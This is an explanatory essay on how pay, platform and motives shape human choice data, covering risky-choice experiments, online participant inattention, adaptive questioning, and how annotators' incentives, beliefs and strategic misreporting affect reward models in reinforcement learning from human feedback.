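In one of the 2018 competition's experiments, students averaged about $11 for 45 minutes. The online workers earned much less, but a single choice affected their pay about as much. Each student made 750 choices and each worker made 200. If the laboratory amounts were in shekels, choosing an option worth one shekel more raised a student's expected pay by about 0.04 cents. Choosing an option worth one dollar more raised a worker's expected pay by 0.05 cents.

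Treating negative outcomes as zero also changed some of the questions. Most people would rather have nothing than toss a coin to win or lose $100. Under the online rule, the toss brings either a $10 bonus or no bonus, while declining it brings no bonus, so anyone who wants money should take the toss. A researcher who took the $100 loss at face value would think that such a person didn't mind losing money. (The laboratory may have limited losses too, since the lowest payment in each competition was 10 shekels.)

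### Training on one group and testing on the other

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained neural networks on the 2015 competition data or on choices13k and tested them on both. Because the 2015 data covered only 150 problems, they used a method from Bourgin and colleagues, first training the network to imitate BEAST on many computer-generated problems and then fitting it to the human choices.

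The table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing an option. Each figure is the root mean squared error on problems held back from training. Both networks were first trained using BEAST.

| Trained on | Error on 2015 competition data | Error on choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 competition data | 7 | 17 |
| choices13k | 12 | 10 |

No model could predict choices13k perfectly, because only about 16 people answered each problem and chance can easily move their average by several points. The loss from training on the wrong group is therefore the difference between 17 and 10, not between 17 and 7.

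Simpler types of model showed the same pattern. Computer scientists use the term dataset bias when a model learns the peculiarities of one dataset and applies them to data that lack them. If the two groups had behaved alike, a network trained on over 13,000 varied problems should have predicted choices well on a smaller set of similar ones.

### Choosing a clearly worse gamble

The two datasets had few problems in common, so Thomas and colleagues compared the networks' predictions for the same problems. The predictions differed most when one option was much better than the other. In those cases, the network trained on the online dataset predicted choice rates closer to 50%.

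The most informative problems were those in which one option dominated the other, meaning that its chance of paying at least a given amount was never lower and was higher for some amounts. For example, option A pays $12 with probability 5%, $14 with probability 5% and $96 with probability 90%. It dominates option B, which pays $12 with probability 10%, $90 with probability 5% and $96 with probability 85%.

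| Chance of winning | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| At least $12 | 100% | 100% |
| At least $14 | 95% | 90% |
| At least $90 | 90% | 90% |
| At least $96 | 90% | 85% |

Anyone who understands these options and wants more money should choose A, whatever their attitude to risk. In 95% of the problems with a dominated option, students in the laboratory chose the better option between 84% and 100% of the time, compared with between 62% and 97% for online workers. The two groups therefore differed in more than how much risk they liked.

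This suggests that participants made mistakes, though not necessarily random ones. Option B lists two large prizes and option A only one, so someone who chooses by counting large prizes will pick B every time. A group that often makes this mistake would lean toward B in this problem, and adding more participants would not remove the bias.

### Making a laboratory network careless

To test whether random mistakes could explain the gap, Thomas and colleagues added two kinds of noise to the laboratory-trained network. Some people guess, choosing each option half the time. The others choose as the laboratory network predicts, but less precisely. If P is the laboratory network's prediction, the new prediction is

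log-odds of P* = f × log-odds of P

new prediction = 0.5g + (1 − g)P*

Thomas and colleagues estimated that the share of people who guess, g, is 0.276, and that the ratio of online to laboratory choice precision among everyone else, f, is 0.624. With these estimates, a laboratory prediction of 60% becomes 55%, 80% becomes 65%, and 95% becomes 76%.

This reduced the network's typical error on choices13k from 17 points to 12, compared with 10 for the network trained on choices13k. On the laboratory data, the same change raised the error from 7 points to 12. Noise with two parameters can therefore account for most of the gap between the datasets.

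However, Thomas and colleagues estimated both parameters from choices13k itself, so someone moving a laboratory model to a new platform would first have to collect some choices there. The formula is also too simple to be exactly true, because it assumes that the same share of people guess in every problem, however easy the problem is.

In 2021 Peterson and colleagues reported that a flexible network trained on choices13k predicted the choices in that dataset better than any theory people had proposed. Thomas and colleagues point out that this network had also learned the extra noise. Its predictions may be excellent for Mechanical Turk, but anyone who treats them as preferences will underestimate how much people care about the difference between two gambles. Preference labels used to train language models can mislead in the same way.

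### Pay, platform or people?

These datasets can't show whether low online pay caused the noise, because the groups also differed in country, occupation, surroundings, number of repetitions and amount of feedback. Students made 20 choices with feedback in every problem, so they had more chances to notice a mistake. Both groups received real money for their choices, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of hypothetical stakes.

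*The Experimenters' Dilemma* (Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson, 2021) provides better evidence. People in a laboratory and on two online platforms, Mechanical Turk and Prolific, played the same four two-person games. In two of the games, cooperating earned a player more whatever the other player did and also raised the players' combined earnings, so neither a selfish nor a generous person had a good reason to refuse. In one of these two games, a player who cooperated earned $17 instead of $16 if the other player cooperated, and $12 instead of $10 if the other did not.

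| | Laboratory | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 74 | 385 | 548 |
| Fixed pay | $6 | $1.60 | Up to $1 |
| Chance of payment for one of the four games | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Refused to cooperate in at least one of the two easy games | 11% | 12% | 37% |
| Estimated share who ignored the incentives | 14% | 19% | 60% |

The estimates in the last row are higher because someone who chooses at random gets both easy games right a quarter of the time. On Mechanical Turk, some people also seemed to pick whichever option came first. Everyone in the table had passed a comprehension test.

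Participants on Prolific and Mechanical Turk had the same 10% chance of receiving the same payoffs, but about three times as many ignored the payoffs on Mechanical Turk. The small difference in fixed pay seems unlikely to explain the gap, so who uses the platform probably matters a great deal. Prolific participants were nearly as attentive as students who were certain to be paid for a game. But we can't apply the 60% figure to choices13k, because Gupta and colleagues suggest that data quality on Mechanical Turk had recently fallen, and their data are newer than choices13k.

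Prolific participants differed from laboratory participants in more than attention. The other two games were prisoner's dilemmas, like the Community Game. Defecting gained a player $6 or $7 in one game and $1 or $3 in the other, depending on what the other player did. Earlier laboratory results suggested that cooperation would be about 14 percentage points higher in the game with the smaller gains. If 19% of Prolific participants had chosen at random and the rest had behaved like laboratory participants, the increase would have been about 11 points, but it was 1 point.

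When Gupta and colleagues used more extreme games on Prolific, cooperation changed by 26 points, about half the change they expected in a laboratory. Prolific participants may have different preferences about cooperation. They may also have cared less about money they had only a 10% chance of receiving. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly vary the chance of payment among people on the same platform.

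### Noise that depends on the question

A single noise setting for a whole dataset may also be too crude. In 2025, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues published *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, a study of 93,460 decisions by 4,900 Prolific participants. Each person played about 20 of 2,416 two-person games for money, without feedback between games.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much of a neural network's improvement over random guessing each model achieved. The Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard prediction, achieved 22%. A model of players with limited strategic reasoning, risk aversion and one fixed level of noise achieved 82%. A model in which players' own noise and the noise they expected from the other player could vary from game to game achieved 96%.

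People seem to choose less precisely in complicated games, so choice precision in the logit formula depends on the question as well as on the person and the reward. If a dataset's questions about one kind of option are more complicated than the rest, a model with fixed precision may underestimate how much people care about that option.

In a second experiment, the complexity index from the first was again related to how long people took, and also to how unsure they felt about their choices, though both correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24). These results show that the index works on new data, but not that the estimated noise would be the same under a different payment rule.

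### AI models in place of participants

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested whether general AI models could stand in for participants. It compared eight large language models with ten decision models, which read a description and a question and give each available answer a probability. The human data came from three sources with different stakes.

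1. In a survey, US households said what they would do if their income were 10% higher or lower than expected. Nothing depended on their answers.
2. In five classic games, people made choices such as how much money to share. Saxena and colleagues treat these as real choices because people acted instead of saying how they would act. But an action in a game has real stakes only if the money is real.
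3. In a field experiment, applicants for a call-center job chose between positions with different wages and working arrangements, such as working from home.

In the survey and the job experiment, the four decision models with the best scores on a general benchmark matched the spread of human answers better than every language model did. In the games, they matched it better than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons. Language models tended to give the most typical human answer too often.

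Saxena and colleagues tested four decision models, each with two answer formats. In three of these eight tests, the model matched the human answers worse than giving every answer the same probability. In the other five it did better, but by at most 2.4% of the range of possible answers.

The job experiment is the most revealing about stakes because an estimated 25% to 30% of applicants chose at random even though they were applying for a real job. Saxena and colleagues removed this inattention from the human results before comparing them with the models, which showed very little inattention. Suppose 28% of applicants choose at random and 90% of the others prefer working from home at a certain wage. Then 79% of all applicants will choose it, while a model that matches the attentive applicants will predict 90%. Which figure is more useful depends on whether an employer wants to know applicants'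 preferences or their actual choices.

The models reproduced parts of all three datasets, though the published results may have been in their training data. Because the questions differed between sources, the comparison can't show whether a model can predict how people's answers change when their choices have real consequences.

### When an answer affects the next question

Collecting choices is expensive, so researchers sometimes use each answer to decide what to ask next, a method called active learning. For example, if someone prefers $4 to a lottery, the researcher doesn't need to ask whether she prefers $5 to the same lottery. But a participant who knows how the researcher picks the questions can lie to get better offers.

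An example in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) can be put in dollars. A woman values a lottery at exactly $3 and takes the money when she is indifferent. The researcher searches for this value among whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $7, each time asking her to choose between the lottery and the middle amount, then halving the range based on her answer. At the end, the researcher picks one of her three choices at random and carries it out.

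| Question | If she answers honestly | If she pretends the lottery is worth $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offered $4, takes it | Offered $4, keeps the lottery |
| 2 | Offered $2, keeps the lottery | Offered $6, takes it |
| 3 | Offered $3, takes it | Offered $5, takes it |

If we count the lottery as $3, she has an equal chance of $4, $3 or $3 if she answers honestly, and of $3, $6 or $5 if she lies. Lying raises her average from $3.33 to $4.67 and is the better choice whatever her attitude to risk. The researcher records a value of $5, and a model trained on such answers would overestimate how much people like risk.

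Random problem selection normally gives participants an incentive to answer honestly, but only if their answers don't change the questions they are asked. A fixed price list with all seven amounts would solve this problem but require four more questions.

A similar problem arises when a researcher raises the offer until the woman accepts, because she can gain by holding out a little longer. Echenique and Prasad prove that the researcher can sometimes correct for this. Under certain payment probabilities, someone whose true value is one of the amounts on the list will accept one step too late, so the researcher can work out the true value to within a step or so.

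The conditions for their proof are very demanding, however. With ten equally spaced amounts, the chance of receiving the accepted amount must fall more than twentyfold with each step. Even if a respondent were certain to receive the first amount, her chance of receiving the fifth would be below 1 in 160,000, so she would have almost no reason to care about her answer at that point.

Their more general approach is to carry out only the final choice and pick the questions so that answering honestly gives the participant the best final options. The simplest version resembles Accumulative Best Choice, with the winner of each comparison going on to the next. A participant who lies can only lose an option she likes better, but the researcher may have to go through a very long list of options, which defeats the purpose of active learning.

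Echenique and Prasad found a faster method for measuring beliefs about which of n events will happen. The number of questions grows in proportion to n^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors. With high probability, a participant can gain at most a small amount by lying, and the researcher can reduce that amount by asking more questions.

These mathematical results apply to people who understand how the procedure works. Most participants in the $2 card experiment couldn't find the best asking price, so many would probably miss a chance to manipulate a series of questions. People who take many similar studies online may learn to manipulate them. A researcher could test for this by giving a random half of the participants a fixed list of questions and the other half adaptive questions. If the adaptive group appears to value the lottery more, some of its members may have been holding out for better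 offers.

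## Human feedback used to train AI

Companies that build chatbots also collect human choices. They show people, known as annotators, two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the chatbot to write more answers like the chosen one. Annotators have their own reasons for choosing as they do. There is good evidence that people choose differently when they know they are training an AI, but it is much less clear how their pay affects their choices.

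### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three steps. Annotators compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores.

Reward models usually rely on the logit formula, with the answers' scores in place of utilities and choice precision fixed at 1. The formula gives the probability P of each choice, and the model's error on a comparison is its loss:

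loss = −log P(the answer the annotator chose)

Training minimizes the loss. If the model scores the chosen answer 1.5 points above the other, it gives that choice an 82% probability, and the loss is 0.20. If it scores the chosen answer 1.5 points below the other, the loss is 1.70, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, which moves them toward the opposite order.

Carelessness again looks like a weaker preference. Suppose 90% of careful annotators prefer answer A, which implies a score gap of 2.2 points. If a third of all annotators click at random, A's share falls to 77% and the gap to 1.2. A still scores higher, but training rewards the chatbot less for whatever made A better. A consistent bias does more harm than random clicking. If annotators in a hurry pick the longer answer because it looks thorough, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher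 scores.

### Where annotators' motives come in

Paying workers per comparison rewards speed. At 20 cents a comparison, a worker earns $6 an hour by spending two minutes on each pair and $24 by skimming each in 30 seconds. Employers therefore check the work, but the checks create incentives too. For example, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recruited only Prolific workers whose earlier employers had approved at least 95% of their submissions. Workers who need such a high approval rate have reason to give the answer they think the employer expects.

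If the employer compares annotators with each other, the check works like a reward for agreement and hides minority tastes. If it compares them with its own researchers, annotators do best by guessing what the researchers like. According to Wu, researchers and annotators agreed only 63% of the time in a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, so many honest answers would fail a comparison with researchers.

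An annotator who follows guidelines reports what the rules imply, which may be what the developer wants. But the rules leave room for interpretation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, comforting to another and practical to a third. Each could answer consistently while judging a different quality.

Annotators may also care what the system learns. If they do, their answers are consequential in Carson and Groves's sense, even if everyone gets the same flat fee. An annotator might reject something she would accept herself, because she doesn't want an AI to learn that it is acceptable.

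### Bargaining with an AI that is learning

The ultimatum game is useful here because a responder who rejects an offer gives up money. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), people on Prolific responded to 24 proposals for dividing $10, which offered them between $1 and $6. Half the proposals supposedly came from an AI and half from another participant. One group learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. In every round, they also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group heard nothing about training.

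In the first experiment, with 213 people, those training the AI rejected offers of $1 to $3 more often than the control group (p = 0.01). The test results imply a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike, and whether an offer came from a person or the AI made no detectable difference.

This could have been self-interest, because the later session promised a bonus rate three times as high and an AI that had learned to make generous offers would be worth money. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group whose AI would face only other participants. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, and both groups differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. So people don't need to benefit personally to change their behavior, although Treiman and colleagues acknowledge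 that some may have hoped others would return the favor.

Rejecting unfair offers cost participants very little in these experiments. They received 5% of their earnings from one random round, so rejecting a $2 offer cost 10 cents if that round was chosen, which had a 1 in 24 chance of happening. If all six offers were equally common, someone who rejected every unfair one gave up about 5 cents on average. Responders in other experiments accepted low offers more readily when the stakes rose, and people training an AI might do the same. The webcam picture is another possible problem, because it may have made people feel watched. A control group that saw the webcam without any mention of training would have tested this.

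The change in behavior also outlasted the training. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five studies in which people shifted toward fairness whether or not they could benefit. Those who had trained an AI kept up the new behavior when they played again, even though they knew their choices would no longer train anything. The researchers call this a habit, though some people may have remembered what they had done and wanted to be consistent. Either way, a developer can't find out what annotators normally prefer by asking the same people again after the training ends.

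Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each. Why participants changed their behavior remains unclear. Kool suggests that the task may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. People "may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he says.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this by having participants train an AI that would respond to proposals they or others made in a later session. A participant who thought only about her earnings should accept low offers, because she would get the money now and teach the AI to accept low offers from her later. In three experiments people rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers conclude that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The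 result is evidence against a careful plan to earn more. But someone could also think hard, decide that an AI should insist on fairness, and reject the same offers, so the design is a better test of whether people put fairness above earnings than of whether they deliberated.

An AI trained on these choices would overestimate how often people reject bad offers in ordinary life. Whether that is an error depends on what the developer wanted, since the participants may have been sincerely reporting how they think an AI should treat people.

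### When exaggeration pays

Other people may want to teach an AI harmful behavior rather than fairness. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately trained Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

An annotator can also distort the result without malice. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) includes an example with two annotators. To make it easier to follow, we can suppose that the first cares only about detail and the second only about warmth.

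| | Detail | Warmth | Value to first annotator | Value to second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

If both annotators are honest, a system that maximizes the average value chooses A, which averages 0.5, over B, which averages 0.375. If the first annotator instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to her, while B still appears to be worth 0.75. The averages become 0.25 for A and 0.375 for B, so the system switches to B. She gains 0.25 and the other annotator loses 0.5.

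She can't state these values directly when she is only comparing pairs, but she can choose as if they were hers. If she answered honestly, she would choose each of two equally detailed answers half the time. To fake a dislike of warmth, she would choose the colder one 73% of the time when the two differ by one unit of warmth.

Misreporting can do much more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case where one annotator pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and the system adopts an answer worth almost nothing to anyone. Standard training on pairwise comparisons has a related weakness. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that it can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point for every option ranked below it. A voter can then help her favorite by ranking its closest rival last.

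It is unclear how often annotators do anything like this. To do it strategically, an annotator would have to care about the finished system, know roughly what the other annotators want, and believe that her few hundred labels matter among many thousands. But Treiman's participants changed their answers without knowing how the AI would learn from them, so people evidently don't need a worked-out strategy to start steering an AI.

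### The price of ruling out manipulation

A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any such method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total value.

The proof uses a result about voting, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If at least three options can win and the rule doesn't use chance, the only strategyproof rule, meaning one where no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, is to follow one fixed voter. Suppose a method follows one of ten annotators. Her favorite answer is worth 1 to her and nothing to the rest, while her second choice is worth almost 1 to all ten. The method picks her favorite, for a total of 1 instead of nearly 10. Allowing the method to use chance doesn't solve the problem. This example is a worst case, and the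 loss would be small if annotators mostly agreed.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and replace the average with a median. Their method estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each feature, takes the median for each feature, and allows for uncertainty by assuming the least favorable plausible values. Suppose three annotators give warmth weights of −0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The average is slightly above zero and the median is 0.2, so both favor warm answers. If the first annotator exaggerates her weight to −2, the average drops to −0.5 and favors cold answers, while the median stays at 0.2.

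The method is only approximately strategyproof, because it has to estimate the weights from noisy comparisons. The most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she makes. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. Leaving aside constants and how well the comparisons cover the possible answers, the shortfall from the best possible result is at most about

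√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding annotators reduces the first part but increases the second. If a developer doubles the number of annotators, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

The assumptions are strong. Preferences must be weighted sums of known features, and the system must be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others. The example with detail and warmth breaks the second assumption, because the only way to get more detail is to give up warmth. Real answers involve many such trade-offs.

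Payments could also discourage lying, and several researchers have designed theoretical payment rules for this. Under one rule, each annotator pays for the loss her report causes everyone else. In the example, the first annotator would gain 0.25 from switching the system to B but pay 0.5, so she would tell the truth. Companies seem unlikely to charge annotators this way, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

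### Do the labels reflect preferences?

Annotators can misreport their preferences only if they have them, and Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that annotators always do. They argue that some answers come from people with no opinion, and that others are constructed preferences that depend on what the question brings to mind.

A search of two public datasets found people who contradicted themselves. In one, an annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, people's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version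 of it.

These contradictions don't cancel out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, and anyone who rates close to the top of the scale has little room to vary. That alone could make strict annotators look more reliable than lenient ones. Removing people at random would also flip some close votes, so the 18.6% is not all due to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

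Wu tested annotators with a trick that psychologists first used with photographs of faces. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. Four times, after a participant had chosen an answer, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

The other 91% is a striking figure, but it isn't an error rate for labels. Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen, and forgetting which of two unfamiliar texts one picked doesn't mean that one picked it for no reason. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation fitted the answer the person had really chosen. In only 21% did it fit the substitute. (Most of the rest were too vague to tell.)

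Some participants probably noticed a swap and kept quiet, since nine described the swap in a questionnaire at the end although they had never objected to one. A worker who depends on approval ratings may not want to tell an employer that its page is broken. If so, the experiment partly measured the incentive to be agreeable. Another result may be more informative about the labels themselves. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when coin flips would have agreed 50%.

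Bad labels can be hard to spot afterwards. Wu randomly swapped some of the labels in Anthropic's data and trained reward models on the result. In the smaller of two models, swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. But swapping about 16% halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, compared with about 33% for the larger model. With half the labels swapped, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random. The scores of the chosen answers still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working.

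### What annotators believe about the AI

A label can also change because the annotator's expectations change. Suppose a self-driving car can take a fast route, worth 10 to the annotator if all goes well and −50 if the car crashes, or a slow, safe route worth 4. She should prefer the fast route as long as she thinks the chance of a crash is below 10%. If she sees the car drive badly and raises her estimate to 20%, she will choose the slow route, even though she likes speed and fears crashes as much as before. In the Community Game experiments, the game's name similarly changed what people expected of each other.

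*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated driving. One group first watched a car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared the same kinds of clips, a faster drive against a more cautious one, to help improve a self-driving car. People who had seen the crash favored caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video.

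The analysis left out a lot of data. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The researchers kept 46 per group and counted only the answers people were extremely confident about. The result is plausible, but the study should be repeated with more participants.

Training usually works best when annotators have accurate beliefs about the agent's abilities. In a computer simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, and its moves had a 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% chance of going astray. Simulated annotators who assumed the right error rate produced the best agent in three of the four cases. When they assumed a flawless agent but the real one was error-prone, it learned to walk too close to the edge. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend showing annotators how the current system behaves. The examples have to be representative, since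 a developer could also choose examples that steer the labels.

### Pay and clear-cut answers

None of these experiments varied what annotators earned. Treiman's groups received the same hourly rate and the same bonus rate in the session that counted, and Wu paid everyone above Prolific's minimum. Neither study can show whether higher pay would make annotators label more carefully, or whether a bonus for the expected answer would make them choose that answer more often. GameLabel-10K can't show this either, because it had no comparison group with a different reward.

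Researchers could directly test how pay affects annotators' stated preferences by giving the same pairs of answers to annotators who earn a flat fee, a sum per comparison, or a bonus for matching the majority. Some pairs would contain a planted factual error, and others would differ only in tone. Pay per comparison should make annotators miss more errors. The bonus for matching might help them catch errors, but it might also make those with unusual tastes hide their preferences when the answers differ only in tone.

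The planted errors also suggest the best defense of human feedback. When one answer is plainly wrong, an annotator will make the same choice whether she wants to be honest, please her employer or agree with her colleagues. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labels about clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences, and they don't want developers to abandon human feedback.

This defense applies only to labels of that kind. Researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time, which suggests that many pairs in Anthropic's dataset are close calls. The share of close calls may also grow. Developers increasingly train models with rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs, and those tasks tend to have clear answers. Human annotators are then more often left to judge tone, harm or political balance, where their preferences are least settled and an incentive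 can change their answers most.
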